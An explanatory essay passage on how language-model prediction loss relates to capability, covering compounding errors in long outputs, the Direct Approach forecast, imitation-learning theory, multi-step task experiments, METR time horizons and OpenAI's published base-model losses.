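Predicting text differs from writing it, so a model could also gain abilities that the writers of its training text lack. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues from this difference that human intelligence is not a ceiling for a model trained on human text. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". The writer only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a predictor has to factor 8051. Similarly, a scientist can report an experiment's result after running it, but a predictor has to work out the result before seeing it. A writer may also spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token.

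The training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but a model won't necessarily improve in that direction. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that. He also asks whether models do their most useful thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting the steps a person would write down. He expected this to remain an empirical question until models came much closer to the lowest possible loss.

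Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objects to Yudkowsky's claim that a model's task is harder than being a human. He argues that brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. He thinks humans and models differ because of what each has to predict and the limits on its computation. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison between brains and language models.

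The commenter titotal doubts that prediction is an efficient route to superhuman ability. Titotal argues that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to predict how people play, including their mistakes, and would lose to a program designed to win. Tom Shlomi replies that many texts state an outcome before describing how it came about. If the training games began with their results, someone could ask the model for a game that White wins and might get better play than any in the training data.

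The primes also show how little such an ability might affect average loss. If a predictor can't factor a product of two 50-digit primes and treats all primes of that length as equally likely, its loss on the first factor is about 110 nats. If one such line appears in every 100 million tokens, learning to factor these numbers would lower the average loss by about a millionth of a nat. Small models beat people at prediction without this ability because much more of the loss depends on ordinary facts, names and habits of style.

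## How small errors accumulate over a long output

Loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else has written. When a model writes a long text itself, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, and a single mistake may ruin the result. A small difference in accuracy at each step could therefore make a large difference to the finished text.

### Success over many steps

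Suppose that a task takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The probability of success is p^n. The model's 50% horizon, the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time, is

50% horizon = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Step accuracy | Loss per step (nats) | 50% horizon (steps) | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
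| 99% | 0.0101 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 6,931 | 90% |

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its loss per step is −ln p. Its horizon, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of making no errors, is 0.693 divided by that loss. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats but makes the horizon ten times longer. This relationship holds for steps that have one right answer. Much of the loss on ordinary text comes from tokens where several continuations are acceptable, and lowering the loss on those tokens may not lengthen the horizon at all.

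The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes his slide, where e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". A Japanese notebook page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces posts in which he allowed that training can reduce e but said that it can't eliminate the problem.

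Even under his assumptions, the argument depends on the size of e. If e is one in a million, the 50% horizon is about 693,000 tokens, which is longer than most books.

### Independent and fatal errors

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the assumptions that errors are independent and unrecoverable are what need testing. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself.

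The formula assumes that a model that has made no mistakes yet is equally accurate on every task and at every step. It doesn't require full independence, because if the first mistake is enough to fail the task, it makes no difference whether that mistake causes others. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for a model, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 1.9%. The average error rate is 1%, but the model completes 25% of tasks with 693 steps. If its error rate were 1% on every task, it would complete 0.1% of them.

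This makes it hard to learn from success rates how errors build up. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall with task length as radioactive atoms decay, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve:

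probability of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and a κ below 1 means the risk seems to fall as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and reports that Ord no longer assumes constant risk. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with constant risk would succeed 0.1% of the time, one with a κ of 0.75 about 2%, and a person with a κ of 0.37 about 20%. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same apparent decline even if the risk on each task is constant. The paper argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this effect from a real decline in risk, but comparisons between different tasks can't.

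Some tokens are also riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) assumes that serious errors happen at key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and uses an estimate from Fang and colleagues that these make up about 9% of a text. If that share stayed constant as the text grew, the chance of success would still fall exponentially, only more slowly. The paper's more hopeful cases require the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each key token and makes none elsewhere. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a 9% share would mean 900 key tokens and a 0.01% chance of success. If the number of key tokens were instead the square root of the length, there would be 100 of them, and the chance would be 37%. A share measured at only one length can't show which growth pattern is more accurate.

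Recovery changes the result even more. For example, a model can often fix a program after running it. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, and at every step after a mistake it has a 20% chance of noticing and repairing it. It will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the task is. If one mistake in ten can't be repaired, such as sending the wrong email, the model's 50% horizon becomes finite again, but at roughly 700 steps instead of the 69 it would be without recovery.

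A supporter of LeCun could answer that a mistake makes the text less like what the model saw in training, so more mistakes are likely to follow. One participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* disputes this, because a text can be very unlike the training data and still be coherent and true.

### The divergence of a whole text

Like the loss, the KL divergence between human text and a model's text adds up token by token, with the average taken over contexts that people wrote:

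KL(whole text) = Σ KL(token t, given the tokens before it)

Per-token losses add up over a text by the chain rule of probability, whether or not errors are independent. A reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A human text of that length is then typically e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the true distribution as under the model. Anyone who could calculate both probabilities could almost always tell human text from the model's.

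A model that is easy to tell apart from a person may always succeed at a task or almost always fail. Suppose people always complete a certain 1,000-token task, and two models each have a loss 0.01 nats per token above the floor. The first model differs from people only in how often it picks each of several equally good words, so it always succeeds too. The second writes as people do, except that at each token it has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake that no person would make. This adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to its loss per token, and it completes the task 0.004% of the time.

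A model's reducible loss limits how badly it can do on a task that people always complete. Sorting all possible texts into successes and failures can't increase the KL divergence between people and the model, and for such a task the divergence after sorting is minus the logarithm of the model's success rate. A model whose total divergence is K nats must therefore succeed with a probability of at least e^−K. With r nats of reducible loss per token, it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of up to 0.693/r tokens. This matches the p^n horizon, but it is a guarantee and doesn't assume independence.

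The guarantee is almost useless for real models because it covers only six tokens at the 0.12 nats estimated for Kimi-K2-Base. Models write working programs far longer than that, so most of their reducible loss must come from harmless differences, mistakes they can repair, or faults that post-training removes.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to forecast AI progress from the same sum. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be at least as good at science. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, as a program can play Go brilliantly without playing like one. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the computation needed to reach that competence.

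The calculation starts with an ideal judge who reads a text token by token, initially thinks a person and a model are equally likely to have written it, and stops when 90% sure. That takes odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average evidence in favour of the right one is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Each token of human text provides, on average, evidence equal to the model's reducible loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, the judge would need an average of about 7 tokens of human text to be 90% sure that Chinchilla didn't write it, and 176 tokens for a model with a reducible loss of 0.01 nats.

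Real judges are slower than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a slowdown factor, with a median of about 53 based on their colleagues' guesses. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. At that median, a model could pass as a scientist for a whole paper if an ideal judge needed 106 tokens to tell the two apart, which requires a reducible loss of 0.017 nats. With the original constants, training such a model would take about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations, some 35 million times as many as training Chinchilla took.

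The *Direct Approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, the research institute where both researchers worked, combines such estimates with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. It gives a 57% chance that AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did will exist by 2030, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI does not present this forecast as its overall view. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett wrote that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting such AI, though he hoped it would be a better foundation than existing models.

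The slowdown factor is a serious weakness because nobody had measured it. By the original constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much computation, so moving from the factor's 15th percentile (roughly 10) to its 85th (roughly 290) changes the required computation almost four-billion-fold. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* also found the forecast sensitive to this guess and to the length of text that the model must be able to fake. It also found that correcting the Chinchilla constants brings the forecast dates closer.

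Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but doubted that people are just slow versions of an ideal judge. People who knew they were slow could correct for it, and he thought it more likely that they sometimes treat evidence for a claim as evidence against it. He also pointed out that a model's output might be nearly perfect except for a rare, obvious giveaway. This matters for competence as well as detection, because a judge may notice an odd phrase at once but miss a false step in a proof, and a single slowdown factor doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

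In the comments on Barnett's post, one reader asked why low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens worse than any GPT model. Barnett replied that his method concerns how easily people can recognise a model's long outputs, and has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. That reply seems right, so people's poor scores in prediction games don't count against the method. The same reader noted that the fitted floor is a limit for one kind of model and may not be the true entropy of text, and that important new papers go beyond everything in the training data. Barnett accepted both points in part. Another reader worried that a developer could lower the average loss by adding text unrelated to science.

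A forecast from this model also persuades only people who already accept its framework. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch AI's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The model then gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly in the tournament, the superforecasters had said 3.75% and the experts 16%.

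### Learning by imitation

The Direct Approach takes the divergence per token as given and adds it up. One question in research on imitation learning is whether the divergence per token itself depends on the length of the training texts. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's recorded actions, as a self-driving car might copy a human driver. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the expert is the author of the text. The usual worry is that the learner sees only situations that the expert gets into, so a car that drifts towards the edge of the road may have no examples of how to get back.

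A bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010) shows how quickly mistakes can add up over a long task. Suppose a model imitating an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in a state the expert would reach, and a mistake can spoil that step and every later one. Over H steps, the chance of a mistake is at most εH and a mistake spoils at most H steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most εH². If ε is 0.0001, this limit is 1 step in a task of 100 steps, but 100 steps in a task of 1,000.

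Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that training on log loss, the loss that language models use, can avoid this growth. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of ways of behaving the learner can choose from. The length H does not appear in the formula.

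The proof compares whole sequences of actions. The probability that the learner and the expert disagree at some point in the sequence is the same whichever of them is acting, so there is no extra penalty when the learner reaches unfamiliar situations. Longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from, and training with log loss makes full use of them. If the chance of a mistake anywhere in the sequence stays the same as H grows, the chance at each step must fall roughly in proportion to 1/H. The theorem is therefore consistent with p^n. A model with a fixed error rate of 1% per step still fails at long tasks, but a model that learns from longer demonstrations can have a lower error rate.

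The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as a Transformer does, or |Π| will grow with length.
- The total reward must not grow with length, as when a task is simply passed or failed. If every step earns a reward, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.
- The expert must be consistent. Human authors are not, and with a varying expert the shortfall generally shrinks only as 1/√n. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H².

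Foster and colleagues tested the theory with learners that had the same design as the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner did no worse in longer episodes. But when it had to close a series of brackets in the right order, it failed more often as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings. Long documents are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because a longer argument or program usually has more to keep track of.

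No language model can represent the distribution of human text exactly, so the first condition fails too. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compared distributions over whole texts using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If a task is scored from 0 to 1, a model's average score is below the human average by at most the square root of this distance. They showed that in some cases a model within ε² of human text exists, but minimising log loss selects a different one. For a text of H tokens, that model's distance is around ε²H until it levels off at a constant. Suppose ε² is 0.0001 and the text has 1,000 tokens. The best available model would score at most 1 point out of 100 below the human average, while the trained model's distance could be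 around 0.1, which allows a gap of about 32 points.

Changing the training objective can only partly limit how errors grow with output length. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this growth can occur under any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. Another method avoids it in principle but takes far too much computation. They also showed that, even for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length, given a standard cryptographic assumption. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how fast errors grow in the models people actually train.

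### Drift in generated text

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured one sign of accumulating error. If a model wrote exactly as people do, it would be as uncertain about the next word of its own text as about the next word of a human text. They found that models became much more uncertain as they went on writing. The table gives both figures as perplexities:

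| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the difference is 0.95 nats per word. The two models trained on Google Billion Words differ by only 0.06 nats on human text but by 0.35 nats on text they generated themselves, so a small gap in ordinary loss accompanied a much larger gap in drift.

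A model with a very low loss could still drift in this way. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that writes as people do, except that at each word it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. If T is 1,000, this adds only about 0.001 nats per word to its loss, which is less than the variation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM experiment. Yet 63% of its 1,000-word texts end in gibberish.

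They also proposed a correction. The ideal form raises the probability of each complete text to a power, rescales the results to add up to 1, and chooses the power that gives the lowest loss on human text. They proved that this makes the two kinds of uncertainty match without raising the loss, but computing it would require summing over every possible text. Their practical version looks one word ahead and makes a word less likely if it would leave the model very uncertain about the next one. This lowered the perplexity of long texts generated by an LSTM by almost 20 points.

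Larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones when they write prose. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. They measured the gap between a model's entropy on its own output and its log loss on human text. On the articles and stories, the gap hardly shrank as models grew, scaling with model size to the power of about −0.05. On code the exponent was about −0.3, so a model with ten times as many parameters had about half the gap. They suggest that a rare token can derail a model that has seen it only once, and that prose has a longer tail of rare tokens than code.

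Large models may still write better than small ones despite these results. Cao and colleagues note that larger models produce higher-quality text, and uncertainty is only an indirect sign of error. Their samples also stopped at 1,024 tokens.

Developers control the drift by making the model choose unlikely tokens less often, for example by lowering the sampling temperature, or through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced uncertainty but raised the loss on human text. They proved that uncertainty can be reduced without raising this loss if other models can accurately predict how uncertain each continuation will become, but their procedure is too slow to use. For now, a model that stays coherent over a long answer may well have a higher loss than the base model it came from.

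## Experiments on long multi-step tasks

If a model gets each step right with the same probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing an n-step task is p^n. Researchers have tested how far real models depart from this formula by giving them tasks that get longer while each step stays easy.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Its accuracy on puzzles about who lives in which house also fell towards zero as the researchers added houses and clues. GPT-3, after fine-tuning on a very large set of multiplication problems, did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on and badly on larger ones.

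Accumulating errors can't explain the whole drop. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit numbers. If GPT-4 had followed that procedure with a constant error rate per product, its accuracy would have fallen only from 59% to about 39%. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method.

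Those results come from 2023 models. Two years later, GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 numbers in a single answer, and current models can write and run a program that multiplies numbers of any length.

### Execution with the plan supplied

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes mistakes while doing it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured only the second kind of failure by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "apple" is 42 and "grape" is −17, the right answers to "apple" and then "grape" are 42 and 25.

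The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and having them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance of making no mistakes would not fall to 50% until turn 69. A fall to 50% by turn 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%.

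Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, including smaller ones that were nearly perfect on the first turn. A single-step test would have shown almost no difference between those smaller models and the larger ones. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes in each family.

They also used p^n to argue that the length of tasks a model can complete can grow fast even as gains in step accuracy shrink. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Another quarter of a percentage point, to 99.75%, doubles it again, though progress would seem to be levelling off on a chart of step accuracy.

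### Errors that lead to more errors

In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the turns went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes alone don't explain the fall.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's exposure to its own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy, while models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the worse all these models did, including the largest.

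The researchers suggest that this happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them. If so, getting better at predicting text could make a model worse at recovering from its own mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also couldn't see their earlier reasoning, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns helped models without such training too, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

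Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. The researchers looked for the largest set of numbers that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six. The table gives results for models that reasoned first, with the error rate that p^n would imply:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
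|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 18.6 |

GPT-5's horizon is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but the implied difference in loss is less than 0.002 nats per step, which is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM experiment. The actual error rates may be higher than the implied rates in the table, because a model can add the numbers in groups or check its total and repair its mistakes.

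Adding numbers from a list is also far simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real tasks, which often allow several correct plans and let the model undo mistakes. However, they found that earlier errors led to later ones in three more realistic tests of agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

### A million steps without an error

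Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors from accumulating, without improving the model. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but almost always failed with more.

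The researchers set out to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and called it separately for each move. Each call included the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next call.

At each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that all the wrong answers agree with one another, and that samples are independent. The probability that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

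1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, a model without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. The chance that voting picks the wrong move is only about one in a billion. The table applies the formula to the whole 20-disk puzzle:

| Accuracy of one answer | Chance of a perfect solution with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | close to 0% | 8 |
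| 99% | 34% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 3 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move. In the experiment, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting works much less well on large pieces of a task. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would write a correct block of 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts, so correct blocks would rarely get enough votes. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on complete answers helped only marginally.

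The main risk to the method was that several samples would make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues had seen no repeated errors when they ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model tended to produce them when its reasoning had gone wrong. This removed some of the shared errors, but it couldn't have helped with a move that the model consistently got wrong, since more votes would have made the wrong answer more certain to win.

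The researchers also had to assume that someone had already divided the task into small steps and found a working strategy. Each step had to depend on little information, and the system had to be able to tell when two answers were the same. The Towers of Hanoi meets all these conditions, and an ordinary program can solve it, as the researchers acknowledge. Writing a novel or finding a new proof meets few of them. The experiment is strong evidence that some long processes can succeed despite a small error rate, but it only weakly supports using voting for most long tasks.

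### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks have no natural count of steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

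In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes some of the tasks. People take a few seconds to pick out the file most likely to contain a password, minutes to write a short script that processes a table, and about eight hours to repair a neural network whose inputs someone has scrambled. Rein says METR wanted to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires, and that the time a human takes may roughly reflect the number of actions in the task. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as others multiply two-digit numbers, although the equation is harder in an important sense.

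METR's 228-task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR turns the results into a horizon. Typically about four professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of tasks it uses an expert's value instead. The model then makes several attempts at every task, and METR fits the curve

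ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants for that model. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). Suppose that t is in minutes, α is 3 and β is 0.5. The 50% horizon is 64 minutes, the 80% horizon is 9 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 7 seconds. A long 50% horizon can thus go with very limited reliability.

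By this measure, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information on METR's November 2026 update. According to that report, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

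### What the horizons leave uncertain

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

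METR responded by adding longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations for one of these tasks, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week time horizon therefore applies to work with a checkable result, not to every week-long job.

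The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

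Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon also don't always mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons for work inside companies may be far shorter than benchmark-based estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how he converted general benchmark scores into time horizons, but METR also reports that models do worse on messier tasks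 and when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole result.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord assumed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task, because a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would then complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The data supported this assumption, since one number per agent was enough to describe the fall in success rates on longer tasks fairly well.

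*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains why Ord gave up this assumption in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the more flexible curve, in which a κ of 1 means constant risk. κ was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. This is stronger evidence than a better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. κ changed little as models improved, so their longer horizons came mainly from a lower risk throughout the task.

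Another result counts against the simplest form of constant risk, in which all tasks of the same length are equally risky. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed on all six attempts for only 1.6% of them. Some tasks are evidently much harder for it than others of the same length, and this kind of mixture can make a constant risk seem to fall.

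This also helps reconcile METR's data with the adding experiment, in which errors became more common as the task went on. METR's falling risk comes from comparing many different tasks, and its agents can use tools and often test a program before submitting it. Sinha and colleagues had models repeat one kind of step, and saw the error rate rise in models that didn't reason first.

The choice of curve matters most when a model must succeed almost every time. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a κ of 0.6 implies about 37 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the κ curve. Ord notes that its 99% horizons are 20 times as long as the κ curve's, which would be about 12 minutes in this example. The data aren't sufficient to determine which curve is right.

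### From horizons back to nats

Few experiments on long tasks measure loss, so the link between loss and time horizon is mostly inferred. METR's time horizons can't simply be converted into losses, because nobody knows how many decisive tokens correspond to a minute of human work. As an illustration, if there were one decisive token per minute, the risk of a mistake were the same at each, and no mistake could be repaired, lengthening the horizon from 5 hours to 40 would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.002 nats. If they made up 1% of all tokens, the average loss would fall by 0.00002 nats, far too little to detect. A real model would probably improve on many other tokens too, so its measured loss could fall much more.

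A model's horizon can also grow while its step accuracy stays the same, if it gets better at repairing its mistakes. In the Hanoi experiment, voting outside the model corrected mistakes without changing the model's parameters or loss.

A longer horizon is therefore not evidence of a lower loss, even though a slightly lower loss could greatly lengthen the horizon. To measure this effect, researchers could take copies of a base model saved at different points in pretraining, give each the same later training and tools, and compare their losses with their horizons. The later training must be the same because it can change how often a model notices its own mistakes.

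## The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Most experiments on loss and ability use models far smaller than today's best. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the base-model losses of their frontier models, which developers rarely do. These records aren't controlled experiments, because each new model differed from the last in several ways. But researchers can compare them with results from dozens of benchmarks.

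### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki thinks that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods are ways of harnessing that intelligence. In his post of 22 November, he gave the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI's researchers already relied on this kind of test, using code that models are unlikely to have memorised because it was never public. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, includes a remark that the company's internal codebase is a very good test because nobody outside has it.

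overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column of the table gives e^−loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the right tokens.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
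| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Loss falls by 0.15 nats from GPT-4 to the mathematical model, almost three times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. This could be a moderate or very large share of GPT-4's reducible loss, depending on the floor for this code. The share would be 29% if the floor were 0.40 nats and 48% if it were 0.60.

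GPT-4 produced no comparable mathematics, so this is some evidence that a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that falling losses have accompanied advances in reasoning and cybersecurity. However, OpenAI also changed the later stages of training a great deal between the two models, so we can't tell from the record how much of the mathematics came from the lower loss.

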